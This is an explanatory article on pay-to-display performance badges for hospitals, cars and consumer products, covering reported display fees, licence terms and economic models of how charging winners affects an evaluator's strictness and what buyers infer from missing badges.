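# Pay-to-display performance badges and AI safety certification

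## What is a pay-to-display badge, and who pays for it?

A pay-to-display badge is a logo, award or grade that a company may show in its advertising only if it pays the organisation that issued it. That organisation, the evaluator, tests or ranks products at its own expense, often without asking the companies it judges (the rated parties). It then charges the companies that did well and want to advertise the result. Carmakers, hospitals and appliance brands all buy these licences. In ordinary certification, the applicant pays for the examination itself. The two arrangements give an evaluator different reasons to be strict or lenient. This matters for AI because it is still unsettled who should pay for safety tests and what they should pay for.

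JD Power, an American market research firm that gives awards to carmakers, banks, insurers and telephone companies, says that it funds its own surveys, that ranked brands do not pay to participate, and that no company can buy a win. Its *U.S. Vehicle Dependability Study (VDS)*, for example, counts the problems that original owners report with three-year-old vehicles. For the 2026 edition, the firm surveyed owners from December 2024 to November 2025. It published the study on 10 February 2026 and two days later issued a press release with the full rankings, which anyone could read for free. The highest-ranked brand in each eligible segment, if it also met certain award criteria, could then sign a licence agreement and pay a display fee to use the award in its commercials.

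A winner that wants to advertise its award must pay for both the study's data and a licence, because the licensing programme "requires subscribing to the study as a prerequisite". Taking part is free, so brands that don't win and winners that don't advertise need not pay anything.

Most carmakers subscribe to JD Power's research data. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group that looked into car awards around 2019, reported that JD Power made most of its revenue by selling this data to the industry. Dave Sargent, a vice president of the firm, said that what consumers see is "essentially a byproduct of that work". JD Power charges display fees on top of this. It gives no price for them on its *Brand Licensing* page and asks interested companies to fill in a form.

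### Hospital badges and their prices

American hospitals buy badges on much the same terms. U.S. News & World Report, a publisher, ranks hospitals by medical specialty. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers set up in 2000, gives each hospital a safety grade from A to F twice a year. Healthgrades, a company, calculates death and complication rates from the records of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. The Lown Institute, a think tank, grades more than 3,500 hospitals on measures including cost, patient outcomes and service to poorer communities. Hospitals do not pay any of the four for their ratings.

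Only the top results qualify for badges. According to the American Society for Clinical Pathology's news item *The Leapfrog Group Releases Spring 2026 Hospital Safety Grades* (2026), 917 hospitals received an A that spring, 740 a B, 646 a C, 55 a D and five an F. Leapfrog licenses a logo only to the A hospitals, according to its *Licensure & Permissions* page. The other 1,446 of the 2,363 hospitals, about 61 per cent, therefore had a public grade but no badge to buy. The Lown Institute divides its results more finely, and its *2026-27 Award Kit* offers hospitals badges on 13 measures. Each badge is for an A grade, a first place in the state or nation, or a place near the top.

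Prices are harder to find than grades. The University of Kansas Hospital told Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, that its contract with U.S. News forbade it to name the fee, but Children's Mercy, another hospital, said it was allowed to name a fee and did. Leys, in *Covering hospital ratings?*, got a price in 2014 by asking a public hospital, which had to account for public money. U.S. News had called its prices proprietary, and a Healthgrades vice president would only agree that the sum was "a lot". Leapfrog gave its price list to the trade press, and Clark (2012) reported it in *Leapfrog's 'License Fees' for Promoting Hospital Scores Rankle*. The remaining figures come from hospital executives who spoke to reporters for PBS NewsHour's *How Good Is Your Hospital?* (2013) and KFF Health News' *Looking For D.C.'s Best Hospitals?*.

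| Evaluator | Hospital | Display fee | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthgrades | A private system in Des Moines | $10,000 to $15,000 a year | 2005 | Leys |
| Healthgrades | NYU Langone, which declined | $145,000 | 2013 | PBS NewsHour |
| Leapfrog | Up to 300 beds; more than 300 beds | $5,000; $12,500 | 2012 | Clark |
| U.S. News | University of Iowa, two hospitals | $39,375 for the year | 2013 | Leys |
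| U.S. News | MedStar Health, ten hospitals | $70,000 | About 2013 | KFF Health News |
| U.S. News | Children's Mercy | $42,000 a year | Undated | Healthcare Dive |
| Lown | Hospitals with top grades or ranks | By quotation | 2026–27 | Lown Institute |

Most of these figures are more than ten years old, and newer ones are scarce. In September 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* still cited the $42,000 that one hospital had paid for a year's use of the U.S. News badge. It announced that the publisher would have to disclose its income from hospitals. Hospitals also pay U.S. News for subscriptions to detailed data, for advertising, and for placement as a "Featured Hospital".

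Bannow (2026), in *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality*, reported that most of Leapfrog's revenue comes from hospitals that license logos and other materials to promote their scores. The founders had expected large employers to pay, since employers wanted to know which hospitals were safe for their workers, but this raised too little money and Leapfrog turned to the hospitals.

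### What the licences allow and forbid

A display fee usually buys the right to use the logo and advertise the result, while announcing the result is free. Under Leapfrog's 2012 terms, a hospital could announce its grade to its staff, in a press release or on its website without a licence, but it needed one for paid advertisements, marketing materials and signs. Leapfrog and Lown still offer winners a free press release template.

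Many of the restrictions protect the advertisement's readers. JD Power reviews every advertising claim before it appears and requires the advertisement to name the segment in which the brand won. Leapfrog barred hospitals from implying that a safety score measured patient satisfaction or overall quality. Healthgrades (2017) required advertisements to state the year of the award and would not let a hospital with its patient safety award call itself "safer".

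Other restrictions keep comparisons out of advertisements. Healthgrades' 2017 guidelines let a hospital list its awards from other evaluators but prohibited any use of competing hospitals' Healthgrades ratings. Leapfrog's early licence did not cover other hospitals' scores either. *The trusted symbol of excellence*, JD Power's guide for award winners, bars them from using the rank charts that appear in the firm's own press releases. The only chart it permits shows the winner's score beside the industry average. Some caution is reasonable, because JD Power warns that its rankings follow numerical scores and "not necessarily" statistical significance, and a chart could make a trivial gap look large. But the words "highest-ranked" could also make a trivial gap look large, and they don't tell viewers who came second or by how much.

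Licences also differ in how long a badge can stay in use after the result is out of date. Keck Medicine, a Californian hospital group, instructs staff on its *U.S. News & World Report* page to take the current badges down after 16 July 2027. Healthgrades was more generous in 2017. A hospital that had won its cardiac award in 2016 and 2017 but lost it in 2018 could keep advertising the old award for another two years if it showed the dates.

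### Five ways to pay for an evaluation

Display fees are one of five basic ways of financing an evaluator, and each gives it a different stake in the result.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | The evaluator's stake in the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the test | The rated party, whatever the result | None in the single case, though a satisfied client may return | A laboratory that bills a manufacturer for each test |
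| Fee only on a pass | The rated party, if it passes | A failure brings in nothing | An auditor that waives the bill when the applicant fails |
| Display fee | A successful rated party, if it chooses to advertise | More winners mean more possible customers | JD Power awards, hospital badges |
| Payment by users | Readers, insurers or other buyers of information | Users must find the results worth buying | Consumer Reports subscriptions |
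| Public or charitable funding | Taxpayers or donors | None directly, though the funder may have views | Medicare's hospital data |

A display fee resembles a fee on a pass in that the evaluator earns money only from good results. Both are contingent fees in the broad sense that payment depends on what the evaluation finds. But someone who refuses to pay a fee on a pass gets no certificate, while a hospital that refuses Leapfrog's display fee keeps its A on a public website and loses only the use of the logo. With a display fee, the evaluator has also committed to a result before it asks for money, which leaves less to bargain over.

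Few evaluators fit only one row of the table. Leapfrog also receives grants and sells its data to users, at 2022 prices ranging from $7,500 to $252,607, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026). Healthgrades sells consulting to the hospitals it rates. A Maryland hospital president who had previously worked in Colorado told KFF Health News that Healthgrades had asked for $30,000 for advertising rights there and offered consulting for more than $100,000.

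Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, now charges companies to display its recommendations. For decades it relied on readers' subscriptions and forbade companies to mention its ratings in advertisements, and older accounts, including that of Consumers' Checkbook, still describe the ban. Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) describes how the ban ended. Around 2016 Consumer Reports began to license whole articles to manufacturers for their websites, and in 2020 it tested a mark for recommended products. It launched the full programme, "CR Recommended", in February 2021 (Consumer Reports, 2021). The page *License the CR Recommended Mark* lists pilot prices of $7,500 per model for six months on a manufacturer's own website and social media, and $10,000 each for online shops and for displays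 in stores. Consumer Reports declined to tell Retail Brew its current prices. Its *No Commercial Use Policy* still prohibits use in advertising without written permission, but companies can now buy that permission. Consumer Reports therefore belongs in two rows of the table, payment by users and display fees.

Its licence requires the mark to come with a link to a summary of the product's overall score, "highs" and "lows", which the hospital badges lack. Readers can reach the summary by clicking on the mark or scanning the code printed beside it. Rob Gentile, who runs the licensing, told Retail Brew that some brands ask whether they can show only the positives. More than half of licensed brands have still renewed each year, according to the agency that sells the licences.

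### A bent grade and a selective display

Two things can go wrong when winners pay, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The first is that payment distorts the grade. An evaluator that earns money from winners has a reason to produce more of them, and it can do so without falsifying scores by adding categories. The 2017 Healthgrades guidelines list nearly 40 procedures and conditions in which a hospital could advertise five stars. Leys quotes a hospital executive who compared the outcome to a children's football banquet where everybody gets a trophy. The evidence on whether money shifts the grades themselves includes the Florida ruling of March 2026, in which the court found Leapfrog's grades for hospitals that skipped its survey unfair and deceptive. Leapfrog filed its *Notice of Appeal* (2026) in May.

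The other danger is selective display, which can mislead patients even if every grade is honest. St. Mary Mercy Livonia, a hospital in Michigan, had an A from Leapfrog in 2013 and a place among Healthgrades' 50 best hospitals in America. But Consumer Reports gave it 47 points out of 100 for safety, citing readmissions, poor communication and too many scans. U.S. News left it off its list of the best hospitals, and Medicare was reducing its payments under a program that rewards quality. PBS NewsHour, which assembled this record, did not suggest that any of the evaluators had cheated; they measured different things. An advertisement that cited only the first two results would have been accurate, but it would have left patients with too high an opinion of the hospital.

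Badges become common when many evaluators award them. The same investigation found that more than 1,600 American hospitals, a third of the total, had won at least one distinction from a major evaluator in the previous year. Around Fort Lauderdale, 21 of 24 hospitals had. A patient there learned almost nothing from seeing a badge on a billboard, because most of the hospitals nearby could display one too.

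### Why it matters who can read the full ranking

A display fee lets a rated party advertise its own good result. The evaluator can charge this fee whether or not it also publishes every result, including the unfavorable ones. Much of the harm from selective display depends on whether the evaluator publishes them all.

If the full list is public, a patient who sees an A on a billboard can check how many other hospitals have one and how the hospital across town did. The list also shows whether a hospital without a badge did poorly or just didn't pay for one. Advocate Christ Medical Center in Illinois won praise from five evaluators in 2012 and paid none of them for a licence because, one of its executives said, the search for revenue "blurs the effectiveness of the ratings processes". NYU Langone did well with Healthgrades but balked at paying $145,000. A patient who saw only their advertising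 couldn't tell either one from a hospital that had done poorly.

The price of access matters too, because someone comparing four hospitals will not buy four subscriptions. Lown lets anyone download its rankings and grades, and JD Power and Leapfrog put theirs online. Consumer Reports charged about $30 for access to its hospital ratings in 2014, so the free summary behind its mark matters more than it would for an evaluator with open results. Even a free ranking may be incomplete. JD Power's 2027 vehicle profiles include Tesla and Rivian models but mark them as ineligible for ranking, and several evaluators give detailed data only to paying customers.

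Publicly available results help only the people who look them up. A Pew Research Center survey from that period found that 14 per cent of internet users had consulted online rankings or reviews of hospitals and medical facilities. Advertisements also reach people who have never looked for a ranking.

### The evaluators' defence

Evaluators reject the charge of a conflict of interest. "A hospital cannot buy an award, they must achieve it," Healthgrades told reporters in 2013. Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, called the charge "absurd" in 2012 and compared her group to Gallup, whose polls, she said, nobody rejects just because Gallup collected the data. She said Leapfrog had considered banning all commercial use of its scores, but it wanted hospitals to compete on safety and didn't want to discourage them from advertising it.

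They also argue that somebody has to pay, and that winners are better able to than patients. When Consumer Reports still refused display fees, Evan Marks of Healthgrades pointed out that its readers had to pay to see hospital ratings, while his company gave its ratings away. CHOICE, an Australian nonprofit that tests consumer products and licenses a similar mark, says it buys products anonymously where it can and puts all its licence income towards its nonprofit mission.

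The claim that an award is not for sale is credible in a narrow sense, because the evaluator ranks the entrants before offering a license, and a winner that never pays remains the winner. But the evaluator still has an interest in having many awards to license, and companies can still advertise their favorable results and leave out the others.

Badge programs differ in how much of the public's information the winners pay for. Winners' support is clearest at Leapfrog, where licences bring in most of the revenue and the public can read the grades of 1,446 hospitals that had no badge to buy. It is less clear at JD Power because, according to Sargent, carmakers' purchases of data support the surveys with or without the awards. U.S. News and Healthgrades keep their fees secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much of their free rankings the winners finance.

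## Why charge for displaying a result instead of for the test?

JD Power can't bill carmakers for a survey they didn't order, but it can charge the winners to display their results. Even when companies do ask for a test, economic theory holds that an evaluator can earn more by charging for display than by relying on an upfront fee, because a seller that has just seen a good result will pay to show it.

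Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, worked out which test and which prices suit the evaluator best. Hard information is evidence that its owner can show or hide but cannot alter, such as a signed test report. Their model has an evaluator, a seller (the rated party) and competing buyers, who move in this order:

1. The evaluator announces a test, a fee for taking it and a fee for displaying the result.
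2. The seller, who knows no more about the product's quality than the buyers do, decides whether to take the test. Only the seller sees the result.
3. The seller decides whether to pay the display fee and show the result.
4. The buyers bid. They pay what a displayed result implies, and for a silent product they pay the average value of the products they expect to be silent.

Buyers who see no result cannot tell whether the seller skipped the test or hid a bad score. Credit rating agencies charge for ratings in much the same way as pay-to-display badges. An agency often gives a bond issuer a preliminary rating in private and typically collects its full fee only if the issuer goes ahead with a public rating.

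The model fits hospital and car badges less well, because Leapfrog and JD Power publish results even when nobody has paid to display them. If every patient read Leapfrog's full list, an A-rated hospital would gain nothing by displaying Leapfrog's logo, so it wouldn't pay to. The model describes these evaluators only to the extent that buyers don't look up the results.

### An exact test with a display fee

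Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that a product is worth its quality to any buyer. The test is free and exact, so every seller takes it, and the display fee is d. Buyers are sceptical and value products with no displayed result at the true average quality of such products.

If sellers display results for all products with quality above some cut-off x, the remaining products range in quality from 0 to x and average x/2. A seller at the cut-off must be indifferent between paying d to reveal a quality of x and staying silent, so x − d = x/2, which gives x = 2d. Sellers display results for products with quality above 2d, and the rest average d.

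The evaluator therefore earns d(1 − 2d) per product. Revenue peaks at 0.125, when the fee d is 0.25 and half the products display their results. At a fee of 0.4, only the top fifth would display theirs, and revenue would fall to 0.08.

Without a fee, buyers' scepticism would lead all but the worst sellers to display their results, because any seller slightly better than the average silent seller would gain by displaying. The fee stops this process partway. With a display fee of d = 0.25, a seller whose product has quality 0.4 receives 0.25 by staying silent, but would keep only 0.15 after displaying the result and paying the fee.

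### Why a lenient badge earns more

The evaluator could replace the exact score with a pass/fail badge. Products of quality t or more may display it, and buyers learn nothing else about the products. Average quality is (1 + t)/2 with the badge and t/2 without it, so passing is worth 0.5 whatever t is. The evaluator can charge up to 0.5 for the badge, and at that fee it earns 0.5(1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.8, a fifth of products pass and revenue is 0.10 per product. With a threshold of 0.4, three fifths pass and revenue is 0.30, so the evaluator triples its income without misreporting any results. The lower threshold reduces the value of a product with the badge from 0.9 to 0.7, but it also reduces the value of a product without the badge from 0.4 to 0.2. Sellers pay for the difference between the two, which stays at 0.5.

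The evaluator has an incentive to lower the threshold under any distribution of quality, not only an even one. At the highest fee sellers will pay, a seller that passes keeps only what a failing product would sell for. The evaluator's revenue is then the average value of all products minus the average value of the failing ones. Lowering the threshold leaves only worse products in the failing group, which reduces that group's average value and raises revenue.

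As t approaches 0, almost everything passes and the evaluator collects nearly 0.5, the entire average value of the products. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found a similar limit for a monopoly certifier. In a class of markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains. Lizzeri's sellers know their own quality from the start, and buyers can see who has taken the test, so buyers assume that a seller who refuses it has the lowest quality. To avoid this, sellers pay for a certificate with almost no information in it. Lizzeri's certifier charges for the test itself, so a testing fee can reward a low standard just as a display fee can.

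### The equilibrium in which nobody displays

The pass/fail revenues above assume that buyers expect every passing product to carry the badge. If buyers instead expect no badges at all, they treat a product without one as an ordinary product, worth 0.5. A seller who passed and displayed the badge would get (1 + t)/2, a gain of t/2. With a threshold of 0.4, that gain is 0.2, which is less than the fee of 0.5. Nobody pays, so the buyers' expectation proves correct and the evaluator earns nothing from a fee that could have brought in 0.30.

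This holds beyond the example. Ali and colleagues prove that any test and fees that can capture nearly all the available gain also have an equilibrium that yields almost no revenue. Sellers prefer the low-revenue equilibrium, and the evaluator may be unable to steer everyone to the other one. Ali and colleagues therefore study "robust" revenue, the most that an evaluator can guarantee itself even in the equilibrium that is worst for it.

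In the example, a display fee just below t/2 rules out the equilibrium without badges, because a seller who passes the test would pay that fee regardless of what buyers expected. The guaranteed revenue is just under (t/2)(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Share that passes | Revenue at a fee of 0.5, if winners display | Guaranteed revenue at a fee just below t/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
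| 0.6 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

A cautious evaluator would lower its threshold to average quality but no further. Ali and colleagues find the same threshold for any distribution of quality when the evaluator can use only pass/fail tests. Display fees therefore still reward leniency, but only up to a point. An evaluator with a strict badge gains by relaxing it, but one that gives the badge to nearly everybody can't count on being paid.

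Real evaluators may be stricter than in either calculation. Leapfrog gave an A to 39 per cent of hospitals in spring 2026, which would mean a threshold of about 0.61 if hospital quality were evenly spread.

### Why the evaluator always charges for display

Suppose the evaluator charges only for taking the exact test. If buyers assume that a seller who shows no result hasn't taken the test, they will pay 0.5 for that seller's product. The seller can then secretly take the test, show a result above 0.5 and hide anything lower. Half the time this gains nothing, and half the time it gains 0.25 on average, so taking the test is worth 0.125 before the fee. If the fee is just below 0.125, every seller will want to take the test, but if it is higher, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody does.

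An exact test thus guarantees the evaluator about 0.125 per product with a test fee alone and 0.125 with a display fee alone. Charging both fees guarantees more. With a display fee of 1/6 and a test fee just below 1/18, every seller takes the test, and those with results above 1/3 display them. The evaluator collects about 0.056 per product from tests and 0.111 from display, or 0.167 in total.

The test fee is limited by what a seller could gain from the test when buyers don't hold a missing result against sellers. Once all sellers take the test, buyers treat a missing result as bad news, so a seller with a decent result will pay to display it. A display fee collects this extra money. Ali and colleagues prove that the best arrangement includes a display fee, whatever the distribution of quality.

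A test fee is worth adding only if some results are good enough that a seller would profit from displaying them, after paying the display fee, even if buyers thought no less of a product with no displayed result. Such results exist when quality is evenly spread. When a product can only be worthless or fully good, the best arrangement has no such results, so the evaluator should offer the test for free.

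### Why a noisy test pays

This two-valued case also shows why an evaluator with an exact test might not want to use it. If half the products are worth 0 and half are worth 1, a display fee just below 0.5 with that test guarantees the evaluator about 0.25 per product, because only the good half pays.

The evaluator can add a middle score of 0.75 and assign it at random to one in nine of the worthless products and one in three of the good ones. Three quarters of the products with that score are good, so the score is an accurate estimate of their average value. Their sellers will also pay to display it. The share of products with a displayed score rises from a half to five ninths, and guaranteed revenue rises to about 0.278.

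Mixing more good products into the middle score would backfire, because buyers might then expect every seller with that score to stay silent. They would offer more for products with no score displayed, and those sellers would find it worthwhile to save the fee. The best test has a continuous range of passing scores. It passes every good product and about 26 per cent of the worthless ones, and it guarantees the evaluator 0.316, which is 63 per cent of the most it could take. Buyers know the scores are noisy and discount them accordingly, so on average they don't overpay.

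This preference for noise depends on selling a single result. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) lets the evaluator sell several tests at separate prices. In its example, a plot of land has a three in four chance of being stable enough to build on. An engineer who sells one accurate report can guarantee an income of about 3/16 (0.19). The engineer could instead sell one report on sinkholes and another on how compact the soil is, where a good result on either proves the land stable. If each is priced just below 1/8, the landowner always buys both, and the engineer gets about 0.25.

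When quality is evenly spread, selling many small tests can bring in close to twice the guaranteed revenue of selling one. The best series of tests also eventually reveals the product's true value, so the evaluator no longer needs noise. The paper is about charges for tests, but it suggests one reason an evaluator such as Healthgrades might divide a hospital's performance into dozens of separately advertised results. Splitting doesn't always help. If the land had to pass on both sinkholes and soil to be usable, selling the two reports separately would earn the engineer nothing extra.

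### Income without social value

In the example with the exact test and a display fee of 0.25, buyers pay an average of 0.75 for the half of products sold with a displayed result and 0.25 for the other half. The overall average is 0.5, the same as it would be without the evaluator. Sellers would then keep the full 0.5, but with the evaluator they keep 0.375, so the evaluator's 0.125 comes entirely from sellers.

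Sellers would be better off if they all refused the test. But they can't refuse credibly, because buyers can't tell a seller who refused from one who is hiding a bad result, and each seller would be tempted to take the test in secret. If buyers could see who had taken it, a seller with no private knowledge of the product could decline and still get the average price.

Ali and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's profits do not by themselves show that its information benefits anyone else, but they do not conclude that ratings are useless. Their model deliberately leaves out the usual benefits of ratings by assuming that all buyers want the same thing and that sellers cannot improve their products. For example, the model excludes the benefit to a patient who chooses a safer hospital because of its grade.

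### Would different fees or disclosure rules remove the incentive?

Requiring sellers to disclose bad results would not by itself make an evaluator stricter, according to the model in *Optimal intermediary test-design* (Aboutalebi and Pant, 2022). The paper considers an evaluator who sells tests to people who want to prove their ability, and compares full disclosure with letting test-takers choose whether to disclose. Letting them hide bad results attracts weaker candidates and brings in more fees, but it also makes the test less informative. Once the evaluator has adjusted the test's difficulty, these effects cancel out and the evaluator earns the same under either rule. In both cases, the evaluator sets the easiest test that will still convince the people who rely on the result.

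Mandatory disclosure could even leave the public with less information. *Disclosure in Markets for Ratings* (Weksler and Zik, 2023) models companies that have some idea of their own value before they buy a rating, and finds that voluntary disclosure always gives the market more information than mandatory disclosure does. Buying a rating is riskier under mandatory disclosure because the company can't hide a bad one.

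Another remedy is a flat fee, paid in advance whatever the result, which American reformers proposed for credit ratings around the time of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that a flat fee need not reduce the certifier's maximum profit, because the certifier can adjust how much it reveals. A certifier that can vary its fee by grade can maximise its profit by giving exact grades and charging more for better ones, but one limited to a flat fee has to put good and bad sellers in the same grades so that all of them are willing to pay.

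Their result also qualifies the argument about lenient badges. If the evaluator in the example could charge each seller a display fee equal to the product's quality, and buyers assumed that any product without a displayed result was of the worst quality, the evaluator would collect 0.5 per product with an exact test and would gain nothing from blurring the results. Leniency raises the evaluator's revenue when every winner is charged the same price. Leapfrog's 2012 prices fit this case because they varied only with a hospital's size.

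A coarse grade isn't necessarily bad for the public, either. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) argues that a very precise certificate leads a profit-seeking certifier to set a fee so high that only some sellers buy. Buyers then can't tell an untested product from a concealed failure. With a less precise certificate, the certifier can charge a lower fee that every seller will pay, and the market may learn more in total. The paper notes that about half of American municipal bonds carry finely graded credit ratings, while Energy Star, the government's much coarser energy-efficiency label, covers 96 per cent of the dishwasher market.

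### Which conclusions survive in real markets?

The example has only one evaluator. Suppose that evaluator sets a threshold of 0.4 and a rival offers a stricter badge at 0.7. Products with the strict badge are worth 0.85 on average, and the average for those with only the lenient badge falls to 0.55. Sellers above 0.7 would pay up to 0.30 more for the strict badge, so strictness can now be profitable. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn.

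But competition also lets sellers shop around and display only their best rating. Ali and colleagues expect this might let sellers keep more of the gains. It might also start a "rat race" in which buyers count badges and every seller has to acquire several. According to *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, shopping does no harm if buyers can see which ratings a company has sought and the company can display the ones it has bought at no further cost, because it then displays them all. A display fee violates the second condition, so a seller may keep a result private just to save money.

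The claim that the evaluator adds no social value also depends on assuming that quality is fixed. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose how good to make their products. In their model, the certifier gives buyers better information, which gives sellers more reason to invest in quality and makes the market more efficient. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. The pass/fail example suggests part of the reason. A display fee of 0.5 equals the whole reward for passing, so no seller would spend anything to reach the threshold. At a lower fee, sellers might invest enough to reach it, but they would have no reason to exceed it.

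The example also assumes that the evaluator keeps its word about the threshold, although it has no reputation to lose. Suppose instead that it could secretly pass everything for a year, after which buyers would find out and never pay for the badge again. With an announced threshold of 0.8, cheating brings in an extra 0.40 once and costs 0.10 in every later year, so honesty pays only if the evaluator values each year's income at 80 per cent or more of the previous year's. With a threshold of 0.4, cheating brings in an extra 0.20 once and costs 0.30 in every later year, so 40 per cent is enough.

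Reputation can therefore keep an evaluator honest about its standard without making the standard high. A lenient badge is easier to run honestly because the evaluator earns more from it and so has more to lose by cheating. *Opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) reaches a related conclusion about certifiers whom producers might bribe. Patient certifiers can disclose everything and still resist bribes, while less patient ones may be able to resist them only if their grades are noisy.

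The buyers in these examples know exactly how to read a badge, but sales need not fall if buyers make mistakes. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) studies firms that pay to publish reports which investors read with random errors. At some prices there are two equilibria. In the one with more disclosure, only firms with terrible news stay silent, and silence is so damaging that almost every firm pays. A higher price can increase disclosure in this equilibrium. The paper uses the model to explain why companies widely buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that are expensive and unreliable.

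Their investors make errors but allow for them correctly. Buyers who are wrong about the threshold do worse. If they believe that a badge requires 0.8 when it requires 0.4, they pay 0.9 for products with a badge, which are worth 0.7 on average, and 0.4 for products without one, which are worth 0.2 on average. They overpay by 0.2 per product on average, whereas buyers who knew the threshold would break even.

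Such a mistake also removes the limit that robust revenue placed on leniency, which existed because buyers valued an easier badge less. If buyers still believe the threshold is 0.8, a passing seller gains at least 0.4 by displaying the badge, however low the true threshold t is. The evaluator can charge just under 0.4 and earn almost 0.4(1 − t), which is 0.08 when t is 0.8, 0.24 when t is 0.4, and 0.40 when everything passes.

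## What does a missing badge mean, and do people notice it?

Buyers can misread both displayed and missing badges. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument, now called unravelling, that buyers should assume a missing result is very bad. If real buyers reasoned this way, selective display would not mislead them, because they would think less of every product without a badge.

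Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that every seller has an exact test result and can show it for free.

1. Readers start by valuing a silent product at the overall average, 0.5. Every seller with a result above 0.5 gains by showing it.
2. Readers realise that only products below 0.5 are still silent, so they value silence at 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by showing their results too.
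3. Readers lower the value of silence to 0.125, more sellers show their results, and so on. Each round halves the value of silence, until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking.

The argument works only if sellers cannot lie and disclosure costs little (World Economic Forum, 2015). Readers must also know that the seller has a result and wonder why the seller isn't showing it.

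### Innocent reasons for silence

A display fee breaks the unravelling argument's assumption that disclosure is cheap. In the earlier example with a fee of 0.25, even a seller whose product has a quality of 0.49 doesn't disclose it, so buyers would be too harsh if they followed the argument and assumed that every undisclosed product had a quality of zero. Outside the model, even an excellent hospital may decline to buy a badge, as one in Illinois did.

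A missing badge is also ambiguous when readers don't know whether a product was tested. Suppose that display is free but only half the sellers have had their products tested, and nobody else can tell which half. The untested products are worth 0.5 on average, so sceptical readers value a product without a badge at about 0.41. Tested sellers whose products are worth less than that hide their results, and those products, worth about 0.21 on average, sell for twice as much. Even though these readers reason correctly, they can't tell the untested products from the ones that tested badly.

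Some sellers stay silent about their credentials because their quality is so high. For *Strategic Disclosure* (2014), Luca and Smith visited the websites of 240 American business schools in spring 2012 and recorded which rankings each school mentioned on its main pages. They also recorded mentions of accreditation by the Association to Advance Collegiate Schools of Business (AACSB), which almost every school in the sample had.

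| Rank in U.S. News | Mention any ranking | Mention AACSB accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 78% |

The best schools were the least likely to display their rank, although unravelling predicts that they will be the first to do so. Luca and Smith explain this as countersignalling: applicants already think highly of Stanford, so Stanford can show confidence by not mentioning its rank. Business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to display a ranking. Since nearly all the schools had AACSB accreditation, a school that advertised its accreditation was probably one with a low rank or none, and an applicant who took the logo as a mark of distinction would have been wrong.

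Luca and Smith found that 72 per cent of the schools that did mention a ranking obscured unfavourable details, for example by writing "top 20" when they were exactly 20th, dropping the words "in the Northeast", or citing an old ranking without the current one. Applicants could have checked any of these claims, since the rankings were public.

A newer study suggests that a school may lose little by being absent from a ranking. *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be a Losing Strategy for Business Schools* (Poets&Quants, 2026), written by the researcher, explains that the study examined how results in 13 evaluations, including rankings and accreditations, combined to attract prospective students, measuring their interest by where they sent their admission test scores. *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'* (Ethier, 2026) reports that the study covered 144 MBA programmes and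 found that skipping a ranking could help a school as much as topping one. But a school that skips a ranking has no result to hide, so applicants who aren't put off by its absence are not necessarily naive.

### What happens if readers are naive

Naive readers infer nothing from a missing badge. Suppose they value every product without a badge at the overall average of 0.5, and the display fee is 0.25 as before. A seller now gains by displaying only if quality minus 0.25 exceeds 0.5, so only products above 0.75 carry a badge. Products without a badge range from 0 to 0.75 and are worth 0.375 on average, so readers overrate them by an average of 0.125.

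| | Sceptical readers | Naive readers |
|---|---|---|
| Products that display | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
| True average of silent products | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Value readers give them | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator's income per product | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Every badge in this example is accurate, and readers correctly value the products that carry one. They misjudge only the three quarters of the market without badges. Their naivety also halves the evaluator's income, because a seller with a quality of 0.6 has no reason to pay to display a badge when it can earn 0.5 without one. An evaluator funded by display fees would therefore benefit from teaching the public to be suspicious of products without badges.

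Abolishing the fee would increase the error. If display were free, naive readers would see results for every product above 0.5, but they would still value the other half at 0.5 when it was worth 0.25 on average. Averaged over all products, they would overpay by 0.125, compared with 0.094 when display costs 0.25. The naive guess is less wrong with the fee because some fairly good products are then among those without displayed results.

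A few sceptics might not correct the price either. If buyers bid against each other, two naive bidders are enough to push the price of a product with no badge up to 0.5, and the sceptics don't buy it.

### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender showed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so staying silent was a sensible response to the receivers they faced.

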